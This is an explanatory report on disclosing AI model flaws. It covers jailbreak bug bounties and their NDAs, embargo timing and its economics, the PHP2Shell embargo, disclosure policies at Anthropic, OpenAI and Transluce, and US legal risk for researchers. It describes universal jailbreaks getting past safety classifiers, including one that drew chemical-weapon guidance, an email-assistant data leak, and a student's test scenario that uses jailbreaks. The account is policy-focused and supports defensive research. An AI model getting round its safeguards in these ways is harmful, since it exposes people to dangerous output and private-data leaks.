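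The NDA for the spring round covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. OpenAI (2025) had used the same wording for its GPT-5 bounty the year before. The term "findings" is so broad that the agreement appears to forbid a participant from telling a legislator that the safeguards failed. An agreement limited to prompts and answers would still keep the dangerous material secret.

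Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to block dangerous answers. Participants get free access to a model for testing and a set of harmful biological questions to try. Anthropic scores the answers with an internal rubric and decides at its sole discretion whether a jailbreak reveals enough to qualify.

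Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's express consent, they may not disclose the questions, the safeguards, the names of other participants or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. The public could therefore learn that a biologist had tested Claude, but not whether she had broken its safeguards. Anthropic may indefinitely keep, share and publish everything that participants submit.

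If the biologist then finds that her technique also works on a rival's model, the NDA has no stated exception that would let her warn the rival. Yet in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers conventional vulnerabilities, Anthropic asks researchers to report a shared vulnerability separately to every affected organisation. In the terms of its public security bounty, it also promises never to restrict such reports. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time the company waits before publishing flaws in other people's software to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, but its own biological NDA has no stated end.

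### Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic has shown that it can run a jailbreak programme with looser rules. After a reported jailbreak contributed to the suspension of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit potential cyber jailbreaks of the model through HackerOne. The table compares this programme with Anthropic's other two, and relies on AI Frontiers for the terms of the cyber programme.

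| | Biological jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks | Conventional vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may submit | Accepted applicants | Anyone | Anyone, subject to sanctions rules |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 | None | Yes |
| NDA | Yes | No | No |
| Publication | Only with express consent | After agreeing the timing | After written confirmation |
| Warning other developers | No stated exception to the NDA | Allowed | Allowed |

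In its public security bounty, Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but it also asks them to stay silent until it confirms in writing that they may publish. It sets no deadline for that confirmation.

In their AI Frontiers article, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave, head of the non-profit FAR.AI, attribute the difference between the biological and cyber programmes to pressure on Anthropic to show the US government that it had a credible process for cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic faced no such pressure over biology. The timing supports this explanation, but the two fields also differ. Security staff can use public information about an attack to strengthen their systems, while the public has no comparable way to protect itself against a pathogen. That could justify stricter control of biological prompts and answers,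 but it does not explain why the biologist should need permission to warn another developer.

### The case for secrecy

Neither company publishes a full defence of its NDA, but some arguments for confidentiality are clear. A working biological jailbreak could help someone obtain dangerous information before the developer blocks the jailbreak. Publishing the test questions would reveal what the developer considers most hazardous and make the test easier to game. Details of the filters could help later attackers. A jailbreak that one company has fixed may still work on other companies' models, which is probably the best argument for keeping resolved cases confidential.

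Closed entry also has practical advantages. Anthropic limited its programme to invited researchers so that it could give timely feedback, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). This is a reasonable concern given what happened to curl's volunteers. Vetting also makes a company less likely to give harmful questions to someone who wants the answers. Anthropic also says it wants to give people a legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public.

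These arguments support keeping prompts, answers and filter details confidential, in some cases for a long time. They give much less support to a ban on disclosing that a safeguard failed, how serious the failure was or how long the repair took. They also support telling other developers about a shared flaw, because a jailbreak that still works on their systems stays dangerous until they hear of it.

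### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's criticism

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak early can cause serious harm, but they argue that current NDAs protect companies' reputations more than public safety. They also object that developers grade reports about their own products, usually against criteria that outsiders cannot see. A developer that advertises its safeguards has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many developers and has contacts inside them, yet in Gleave's experience companies dispute the severity of findings, set their own repair schedules and do not guarantee that they will act.

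Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page offers a form for universal biological jailbreaks that is open to people outside its bounty, and the company's security policy gives an email address for other jailbreaks. The two authors' claim that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to send a jailbreak related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is therefore too strong for Anthropic. Their claim that outsiders lack a dependable process is better supported, because neither page promises a reward, a deadline for repair or permission to publish findings about model behaviour.

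Google directs people to reporting tools inside its products. When researchers tried the "thumbs-down" button, they received no acknowledgement and could not track the complaint. They could flag an answer but could not explain the technique that had produced it. Google says it avoids a jailbreak programme because such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. The researchers reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after learning from a few examples.

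xAI, now called SpaceXAI, excludes model problems from its bounty and asks people to email them to a safety address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to that address, with screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

This account of a single report comes from the person who sent it, and xAI may have acted without replying. But someone who reports a flaw and hears nothing cannot tell whether the company has fixed it, rejected the report or never opened the email, and so has no basis for deciding whether publication is safe. Not replying to a report about chemical weapons is a serious failure, whatever xAI did internally.

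Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company might avoid documenting risks because the records could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. They also cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm caused by frontier AI, as evidence that developers worry about liability. OpenAI later withdrew its support after public criticism, and Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start.

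The argument that companies ignore reports to avoid liability is plausible but unproven. OpenAI's testimony shows that it is concerned about lawsuits, but doesn't show that it habitually ignores reports, and it is one of the few companies that pay for jailbreaks. Ignoring an email is also legally risky, because the sender keeps a dated copy that a plaintiff could use to argue that the company knew of the danger and did nothing. Understaffing would explain an automated reply equally well.

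### The British principles

In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint post about adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards, listed on the institute's website as *From bugs to bypasses*. It covered both bounty and disclosure programmes. According to Professional Security, the advice on running them drew on the NCSC's existing disclosure toolkit and on AISI's experience of evaluating safeguards and judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

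Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists their main principles:

- Define the scope clearly, so that participants know what success looks like.
- Review the safeguards internally and deal with the first weaknesses before inviting outsiders.
- Make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them.

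OpenAI's biological bounty has a clear scope because the target is five questions in a new chat. Anthropic gives participants its questions but not the rubric that determines payment. Google's thumbs-down button fails the tracking test if it works as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe.

The British agencies expected well-run programmes to help safeguards keep up with new attacks after release and to encourage responsible disclosure. They also warned that sorting and managing reports could be expensive, and that a company needs sound basic security first. Starting a programme does not in itself make a model safer, and a company without that security may collect reports of bypasses that it cannot handle properly.

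They left the hardest questions for further research, including how open programmes should be, what rewards participants need, and how to judge a bypass without knowing where people will use the model. They also asked how organisations could work together on attacks that transfer between models, the problem facing the biologist who cannot freely warn a rival developer.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

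Barton-Cooper and Gleave's answer is a clearinghouse, a third party that would receive jailbreak reports and pass them to every affected developer. It would work in four stages:

1. Researchers and users submit jailbreaks at any time of year, after the clearinghouse has checked who they are and they have signed a limited NDA.
2. The clearinghouse grades each report against a common standard, with outside specialists checking whether dangerous-looking answers are correct.
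3. It alerts all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that allows time for repairs, and helps the developers share defences.
4. When the embargo ends, it helps the finder to publish, pays a bounty from money that the developers provide, and releases statistics on the number of jailbreaks, their severity and repair times.

The authors want developers to make some changes without waiting for the new body. NDAs should still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but should let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They should also permit reports to governments and other developers. Companies should publish their grading criteria, ideally with an independent appeal, and keep their programmes open all year. A company could adopt these changes by rewriting a contract. They would remove most of the difficulties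 in the biologist's case while keeping the dangerous material confidential.

The clearinghouse would be harder to set up. A collection of working jailbreaks for every major model would attract thieves, a risk FLARE-AI avoids by not storing reports by default. Developers would pay the bounties, so the clearinghouse would need protection from companies that disliked its grades or threatened to withdraw. It could do little about developers that refused to join, and the companies that now ignore reports may be the least likely to volunteer. Gleave's organisation also works in this field and might gain business or influence from a clearinghouse, although that does not make the proposal wrong.

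A common grading standard would make it harder for a developer to dismiss a serious jailbreak as trivial, and published repair times would show which companies act on the reports they receive. But the proposal does not specify how long the embargo should last. If developers could keep extending it, they would control publication much as they do under today's NDAs.

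## How long to wait before publishing

An embargo of any length has drawbacks. If the student gives the maker of the email assistant a year to stop the leak, the company has little reason to hurry, and its customers keep using a product that can forward their private mail. She may publish before the engineers have finished if she gives them only a week, and people who would never have found the attack can then copy it. Economists have studied this trade-off since the early 2000s, but AI has recently weakened some of the assumptions behind the usual 90-day embargo.

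### A model of the deadline

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model disclosure timing as a game between a social planner and a vendor. The planner, which represents a body such as CERT/CC, chooses a protected period of T days before it publishes a flaw. The vendor then chooses τ, the day on which it releases a patch. The development cost C(τ) is lower when the vendor takes longer. Customers lose L(τ, T) to attackers, and they lose more if the patch is late or if the flaw is published before the patch is released. The vendor bears only a fraction λ of the customers' loss, for example through lost sales.

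- The vendor minimises C(τ) + λL(τ, T).
- The planner minimises C(τ) + L(τ, T).

If λ is below 1, the vendor takes longer to release a patch than is best for society, because other people bear part of the losses from the delay. The planner cannot order the vendor to release a patch, but it can shorten T, which increases the vendor's losses from each further day of delay. Arora and colleagues found that the planner should usually shorten T, and that the vendor sometimes responds by releasing the patch on the day of disclosure.

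This simplified example uses invented numbers. Suppose that developing a patch in τ days costs the vendor k/τ, and that customers lose a fixed amount, a, on each unpatched day before the flaw is published and a larger amount, b, on each unpatched day afterward. The vendor bears a share, λ, of these losses. With no deadline, the vendor does best by releasing the patch on day √(k/(λa)), while the best day for society is √(k/a). If the vendor bears a quarter of the losses, it takes twice as long as is best for society, say 90 days instead of 45. A 45-day publication deadline makes the vendor finish on day 45 only if daily losses would be at least four times as high after publication. If they would only double, the vendor takes about 64 days, and customers use software with a publicly known flaw for 19 days.

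A deadline succeeds when the threat of publication gets the vendor to release a patch before attackers learn about the flaw. A deadline is most dangerous when it doesn't speed up the vendor, either because the vendor doesn't care about the harm or because it cannot work any faster.

Arora and colleagues also found that a longer protected period does not always produce a better patch. If some users have a workaround, the planner should publish sooner, although users without one may end up worse off. One workaround is to stop using the flawed AI product, which is easy for someone who tried the email assistant last week but much harder for a company that has built its customer service around the product.

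How long to wait also depends on how hard it is for attackers to find vulnerabilities themselves. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* presents a game in which the vendor discloses a vulnerability by releasing an update, and users decide whether installing it is worth the trouble. Disclosure can be the best policy only if a hacker can easily search for unknown vulnerabilities. If searching is hard, the hacker learns from the update about a vulnerability he probably would not have found, and some users will be slow to install the update. AI makes searching easier, which in this model strengthens the case for disclosure.

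### Evidence that publication speeds up repair

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) tested part of the theory in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. Using combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public source of vulnerability information, they estimated that disclosing a flaw made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, if each unpatched flaw had a 1% chance of being patched on any given day, half would be patched within about 69 days, compared with about 28 days if the chance were 2.5%.

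The study is good evidence that vendors respond to publicity, but the published flaws were not chosen at random, and vendors might have hurried to fix some of them anyway. The data are also from the early 2000s, when vendors shipped software for customers to install and update themselves. Faster patches don't necessarily mean less harm, because attackers read the same announcements as vendors. The 2010 estimate therefore supports having a deadline, but it cannot show whether 30, 60 or 90 days is best.

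### Where 90 days came from

The 90-day convention comes mainly from Google. In 2010 its security team complained that some vendors used "responsible" disclosure as an excuse to leave flaws unfixed, sometimes for years, and proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing critical flaws in widely used software. Project Zero, the bug-hunting team Google launched in 2014, set a 90-day deadline and published flaws automatically when it passed.

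In January 2015, Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch. Microsoft protested that the rigid deadline had put its customers at risk, and Google soon added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a patch almost ready. Since 2021, when a vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero has also held back technical details for 30 days after the patch is released, so users have time to install it.

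A 90-day deadline was a workable compromise between impatient researchers and slow vendors, though not necessarily the best length. It is simple, and because every vendor gets the same deadline, including Google, there is less to argue about in each case. CERT/CC's default has long been 45 days.

### The effect of rediscovery

If other people find an embargoed flaw at a constant rate r per day, the chance that at least one of them has found it by day t is 1 − e^(−rt). The rates in this table are illustrative.

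| Daily rate of rediscovery | By day 30 | By day 45 | By day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% | 26% | 36% | 59% |
| 5% | 78% | 89% | 99% |

Two studies from 2017, before AI was good at finding vulnerabilities, suggest that rediscovery rates were low. Ablon and Bogart, in the RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of a private collection of vulnerabilities within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, put the annual rate for several large software projects at 15% to 20%. If the rates were constant, these figures imply a 1% to 5% chance of rediscovery within 90 days. A three-month embargo was fairly safe at those rates.

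A long embargo also gives anyone else who finds the flaw more time to use it. If others find it at a constant rate r per day, then by day T somebody else will have known about it for an average of T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r days. At a rate of 1% a day, this average is about 31 days for a 90-day embargo and 4 days for a 30-day one. Shortening the embargo from 90 days to 30 therefore cuts the average exposure by about 87%, provided that the vendor has a fix ready by the earlier date.

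Suppose that 30 days after a flaw is reported, the vendor needs another 15 days to repair it. If the chance that somebody else finds the flaw is 1% a day, keeping it secret means that somebody else will have it for an average of about 5 of those 15 days, while publishing it gives it to everybody for all 15. Rediscovery is therefore a strong reason to repair flaws faster, but a much weaker reason to publish before a repair exists. At 5% a day the average rises to nearly 13 days, so secrecy protects users far less, and a warning that lets them defend themselves is probably worth more.

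Rediscovery is less steady than the formula implies. A new AI model may suddenly let many people find a flaw that earlier models missed, and a hint about the flaw can have the same effect. The second finder may also be harmless. If the total rediscovery rate is 1% a day and only one in five rediscoverers is an attacker, the chance that an attacker has the flaw by day 90 is about 16%, compared with 59% if every rediscoverer were an attacker.

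### The PHP embargo

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, released patches for two critical vulnerabilities known as PHP2Shell. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), an attacker without an account could use them to run code on a server under the right conditions. The flaws were in ordinary software, but people had found them using AI, and the embargo showed how quickly others can find the same flaws.

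According to *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026), the security company Calif reported the first bug on 11 August, the security firm Wiz reported it 13 days later, and OpenAI reported the same root cause on 18 September. The Calif and OpenAI reports may not be completely independent, since Calif was working under an OpenAI programme and had used an OpenAI model. Wiz's report is therefore clearer evidence of rediscovery.

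The embargo failed near its end. The vulnerabilities' CVE numbers leaked on 20 October, and PHP brought the release forward by a day while distributors were still preparing their packages. Calif posted a demonstration video by mistake. Chainguard, which had received the patch in confidence as a distributor, published fixed software more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. The PHP Foundation said it had found no working public exploit and accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo. Lorenc also said that his team had found the same bugs in a single night with a frontier model, after a researcher mentioned that a PHP bug was coming.

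Moussouris, who founded the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, compares this with an embargo she helped organise in 2008 for a serious flaw in the internet's address system. Dan Kaminsky, who had found the flaw, asked other researchers not to speculate in public while people installed the patches. A security company accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches came out. She thinks the research community is now too large for a polite request like that to work, and that each extra person who finds a flaw makes a leak more likely.

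PHP's developers took 71 days from the first August report to the release, so a 90-day deadline would have been long enough. A strict 30-day deadline would have expired on 10 September, about six weeks before there was a patch, and publishing the details then would have shown attackers how to break into a large part of the web. But PHP had known about one of the flaws for much longer. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces its history to a 2024 security audit. The developers knew of no way to use it to take over a server and feared that a fix would break other people's software, so work stalled and restarted for months, a delay that a deadline could have shortened.

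### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Anthropic changed its disclosure deadlines in November 2026 in direct response to faster discovery of vulnerabilities. The new deadlines apply to vulnerabilities that the company finds in other people's software using its models and reports to the vendors and maintainers. They do not apply to outsiders who find flaws in Claude and want to publish them.

| Anthropic's rule for flaws in other people's software | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
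|---|---|---|
| Publishes a high-severity or critical flaw after | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishes any other flaw after | 90 days | 45 days |
| Aims to contact a coordinator if nobody replies within | 30 days | 15 days |
| Releases full technical details after a patch has been out for | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publishes a flaw that attackers are already using after | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic gives two reasons. Older policies assumed that people wrote fixes at human speed, but models can now help write them. Those policies also assumed that someone else was unlikely to find the same flaw, but Anthropic says this is happening more often as models improve. It gives no figure for how often, which would help people judge whether 30 days is too short or still too long.

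Anthropic's policy allows exceptions to its new deadlines. The company will agree on a longer timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require changes to a technical standard. The deadlines do not apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed. Anthropic will also supply a patch or a mitigation where it can, and agree on a manageable pace before sending one project a large number of reports.

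Anthropic has not always kept to its own publication deadlines. It left some serious vulnerabilities unpublished for more than 90 days after reporting them, and it is now giving their maintainers another 30 days. This may have been kind to the maintainers, but a vendor that sees a finder let one deadline pass has less reason to expect the next one to be enforced.

Shorter deadlines are hardest on volunteers. Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects with a 90-day maximum embargo. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an April 2026 discussion on the oss-sec mailing list, Stanley (2026) described their processes as "bursting at the seams". The curl project closed its reporting channels for a month that year, long enough that a 30-day deadline could expire before anyone read the report.

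### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI drew different lessons from the PHP case. Its standing policy, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), already covered flaws that its staff and AI agents find in other people's software. In October 2026 it proposed a further process for critical flaws that affect many products at once, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes in five stages:

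1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use frontier models to look for ways round it.
2. Selected distributors, hosting providers and security vendors get early notice so that they can prepare patches or filters.
3. The responders inform governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell a wider circle of distributors and operators.
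5. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

OpenAI's proposal deals mainly with who should learn of a flaw first, while Anthropic's policy focuses on when to make it public. OpenAI suggests that early access should depend on an organisation's role in protecting others, the time it needs and its ability to keep the flaw secret. Maintainers make the final decision. Responders reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaks, attackers use it, a public patch reveals it, or slow repairs leave users at greater risk.

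OpenAI has not decided how long the wait should be and is asking maintainers, researchers and operators for their views. It is also asking how to balance early notice against the risk of leaks, which grows as more organisations are told. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 5 organisations and 39% with 50. But a hosting provider that gets no early notice cannot protect its customers on the day of release. It therefore makes sense to warn a large group only a short time ahead, when the fix is nearly ready, and OpenAI's stages roughly follow this order.

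### Whether embargoes are still worth the trouble

Some maintainers would rather give up on secrecy. Valsorda argues that private reports used to be valuable to maintainers because attackers could not easily get the same information elsewhere, but now attackers can ask their own models. He thinks confidentiality matters much less as a result, and that maintainers should spend their time sorting real flaws from false ones and fixing the real ones quickly.

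Others on the oss-sec list had reached similar conclusions. Stanley was tempted to assume that if one person had found a flaw with a language model, anyone else could easily find it too, which would make an embargo pointless. Coopersmith (2026) replied that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of major internet address servers seemed to agree. Willy Tarreau wrote that embargoes "now play against security", because users remain exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. Allard (2026) answered that embargoes had always been a very poor idea.

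Red Hat, which sells and supports a version of Linux, defends embargoes as a temporary head start for defenders, restricted to the people who need to fix the problem. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), the company argues that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process based on human trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del "Vulnpocalypse"* (2026) makes the same case in more detail, arguing that experts still have to check each finding, judge its real effect, develop a reliable fix and advise operators, and that they need to trust one another to work together. Red Hat benefits from this system because distributors are among the first to receive embargoed patches, but its customers also benefit if they can install a tested patch on the day of publication.

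The two sides disagree less in practice than it sounds. Red Hat wants embargoes typically shorter than 30 days, so it would probably have few objections to Anthropic's new limit for serious flaws. Valsorda says embargoes matter much less than they used to, but not that they are worthless. Both sides want faster repairs, and hardly anyone in this debate defends keeping a flaw secret for three months.

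How long to wait depends on how far attackers' tools are behind the finder's. Valsorda estimated in June 2026 that open models would match the best ones within one to three months. An embargo of a few weeks may keep a flaw secret until the patch is ready if the finder has early access to a much stronger model. If attackers have an equally good model, the embargo protects users only from attackers who have not looked in the right place. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working attack. Open-source projects are especially exposed because they often prepare fixes in public.

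The PHP case suggests that embargoes still have some value for flaws in widely used software. At least one other team found the flaw within two weeks, yet the PHP Foundation knew of no working public exploit when the patch came out 71 days after the first report. Attacks may have gone unnoticed, and Lorenc disputes the Foundation's account. Even so, publishing in August would almost certainly have been worse.

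### What carries over to flaws in models

A company that hosts its own AI model can repair it for all customers at once, so researchers don't need to allow weeks for millions of people to install a patch, as they do with PHP. Attackers also cannot read the repair as they could a public code change, though they can test whether an old attack still works. For a conventional vulnerability in a hosted product, this supports a deadline of 30 or 45 days. EchoLeak took far longer to fix, but partly because it was so unfamiliar, which should matter less with later flaws of the same kind.

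But many flaws in AI models have no complete fix. In Arora and colleagues' terms, shortening the deadline (T) has no effect on when the company releases a patch (τ) if no patch is possible. A deadline may still get the company to reduce the risk, for example by having the email assistant ask permission before it sends anything to a new address. If even that is impossible, waiting mostly keeps customers ignorant, and the finder should ask whether publication would help customers more than attackers.

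The chance that someone else will find a flaw during an embargo also depends on the type of flaw. Finding EchoLeak took a specialist firm about three months, which suggests a low rate of rediscovery. Many more people look for jailbreaks, and users can come across a behavioural flaw such as sycophancy by accident. An embargo on a report of sycophancy protects almost nobody, because sycophancy harms people through ordinary use of the product, without an attacker.

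When a flaw affects several vendors, the finder also has to decide whose repair to wait for. If five companies share a weakness and each has an independent 80% chance of fixing it within 60 days, the chance that all five will be ready is only about 33%. Waiting for the slowest company would usually mean missing the deadline, and one company could hold up a warning about the other four. The fairest arrangement is to tell all of them on the same day and give them the same deadline. If the finder tells a second company 40 days after the first, a 60-day deadline counted from the first notice leaves the second company only 20 days.

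OpenAI's policy for assigning CVE numbers excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and similar model behaviour, which the company directs people to report through separate channels. A researcher who reports a jailbreak may therefore have no public catalogue entry showing when the case began or whether the company has closed it.

### Transluce's two timetables

Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has written one of the few disclosure policies designed for flaws in models. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (version 1.0, August 2026) follows AEF-1, a standard that requires independent evaluators to publish such a policy. It sets a fixed time limit for security vulnerabilities and leaves the timing for behavioural flaws to case-by-case judgement.

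Transluce defines a security vulnerability more narrowly than most security researchers do. The flaw must be reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious people must be able to use it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and a specific, feasible technical fix must exist. The definition generally covers conventional vulnerabilities like data leaks and a small minority of safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks and weaknesses connected with biological or cyber attacks.

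For these vulnerabilities in public systems, Transluce will generally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the flaw. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness. The indefinite NDAs of the biological bounties do not clearly allow such warnings. The student's email leak would probably fall under the 60-day rule, because it exposes private data and the company could at least restrict what the assistant sends.

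Universal jailbreaks fit the definition less well, because developers can often block a particular one but may not be able to prevent the next. Transluce includes them anyway, presumably because publishing them early could do so much harm. That seems sensible, but it means that which timetable applies doesn't really depend on whether a fix exists.

Transluce treats sycophancy, deception, poor handling of mental health and most other problems as behavioural flaws, which it may publish without warning the developer. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the waiting period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. For example, if a chatbot tended to encourage teenagers to skip meals, parents could act on a warning the same day, and attackers would gain little from it. A 60-day wait would be hard to justify unless the company was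 about to release a fix.

This flexibility means that a developer cannot predict how much notice it will get, and an evaluator that wants attention could decide that the public needs to know immediately. A short default notice period, such as seven days for any behavioural flaw, would reduce both problems. It would let the developer point out mistakes without giving it much control over publication.

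Three of the policy's five exceptions let Transluce withhold details of a flaw while still saying that the flaw exists. Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The danger is greatest for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot repair the copies people already have. Transluce may also keep some attack examples private so that it can later test whether a repair works, and it may remove personal information. If a jailbreak has no complete fix, a researcher could likewise announce the failure on a fixed date and keep the prompts private for much longer.

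The exception for binding agreements is more worrying. Developers sometimes give evaluators privileged access if they sign a contract that restricts publication, and Transluce says such a contract may prevent it from following its policy. It promises to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the contract allows. A developer could therefore avoid the 60-day limit by offering better access on stricter terms, and outsiders might never find out.

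Transluce may also give no advance notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a reason to treat researchers decently, and it means Transluce doesn't have to privately warn a company that might respond by suing. But it also leaves the developer no time to fix the flaw before publication, which can hurt customers who had no say in how the developer treated researchers.

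## Legal risk for researchers and safe harbours

A developer that dislikes a researcher's findings can close her account, threaten to sue her or report her to the police. Even a threat that would fail in court can stop a student who cannot afford a lawyer.

Suppose the student wants to know whether a public chatbot encourages teenagers to skip meals. She opens an ordinary account, says she is 14 and asks about dieting in 200 separate conversations. The company's terms forbid getting round its safeguards, but in half of the conversations she uses a jailbreak to see whether they hold. In one conversation the chatbot shows her part of another customer's chat. The company then suspends her account, and she opens a second one to finish the test. In the United States, the risks would look roughly like this:

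| What she does | What the company could use against her | How serious the risk is |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about dieting while posing as a 14-year-old | Terms of service | Low |
| Uses a jailbreak in 100 conversations | Terms of service, copyright law | Suspension is quite likely, but a copyright claim would be weak |
| Sees another customer's chat | Computer-misuse law | Low if it was an accident, higher if she tries to repeat it |
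| Opens a second account after the suspension | Computer-misuse law, terms of service | The highest of the four |

### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American computer-misuse law, makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally without authorisation, or to exceed authorised access, and obtain information. Companies can also sue under it, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an incident counts towards that sum, so 50 hours of staff time at $100 an hour would be enough.

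The student's dieting questions probably don't violate the CFAA, even though they break the company's terms. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled in favour of a police officer who had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database, because he was allowed to use the database even though he misused it. The court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. It left open whether a written rule can put something off limits or whether a technical barrier is required.

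Another customer's chat is off limits under any interpretation. The student did not intend to see it, which is a good defence the first time. But a careful researcher would want to repeat the test to measure how often the leak happens, and each repetition makes it harder to call the access accidental. The student can reduce this risk by trying to make the chatbot leak a chat from a second account of her own, opened before any suspension.

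Opening a new account after the suspension is legally riskier. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled on a company that kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had sent it a formal letter and blocked its IP addresses. The court held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA, but that continuing to access the site after the owner has clearly withdrawn permission can. A suspension notice is less formal than a lawyer's letter, but a court might treat it the same way. The student should appeal the suspension or ask another researcher to repeat the work.

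### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make systems safer.

The policy helps researchers, but it only states how one department will use its discretion, and a later administration can withdraw it. It does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws, or stop a company from suing.

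It is also unclear how much AI research the policy covers. The leaked chat is a security flaw, but bad dieting advice may not be. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department how the policy applied to AI systems, but the department had issued no further guidance by January 2026.

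This gap matters less for most tests of behavioural flaws, because someone who only talks to a chatbot through her own account has probably not violated the CFAA and so has less need of the policy. It matters most for mixed cases, such as a test of a model's behaviour that also exposes private data.

### Copyright law and the 2024 decision

Congress wrote Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) to stop people from breaking the digital locks on films, music and software. It generally forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. AI researchers worry about it because a chatbot runs on copyrighted software and a safeguard might count as a technological measure. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If it counted each of the student's 100 jailbreak conversations as a separate act, she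 could owe between $20,000 and $250,000.

That outcome is unlikely because she already has permission to use the chatbot, and the safeguard she bypasses controls what it says to her, not whether she can use it. A researcher who extracted a developer's hidden instructions would be in a weaker position, since the developer could argue that the instructions are copyrighted and that she bypassed the measure protecting them.

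Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201 on the advice of the US Copyright Office. An existing exemption covers only good-faith security research, and it is of limited use to someone testing a hosted chatbot. Researchers can rely on it for a device they have lawfully acquired, but they need the owner's or operator's permission to do research on someone else's computer.

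Jonathan Weiss therefore petitioned for a separate exemption for research on generative AI, including research into biased or sexually explicit output. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) lists the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner among the request's supporters. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Copyright Office on these exemptions, also favoured an exemption modelled on the one for security research.

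The U.S. Copyright Office doubted whether section 1201 was the real obstacle. At a hearing in April 2024 (*Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4*, 2024), an official asked supporters which copyrighted works and protective measures they meant, and how their methods counted as circumvention.

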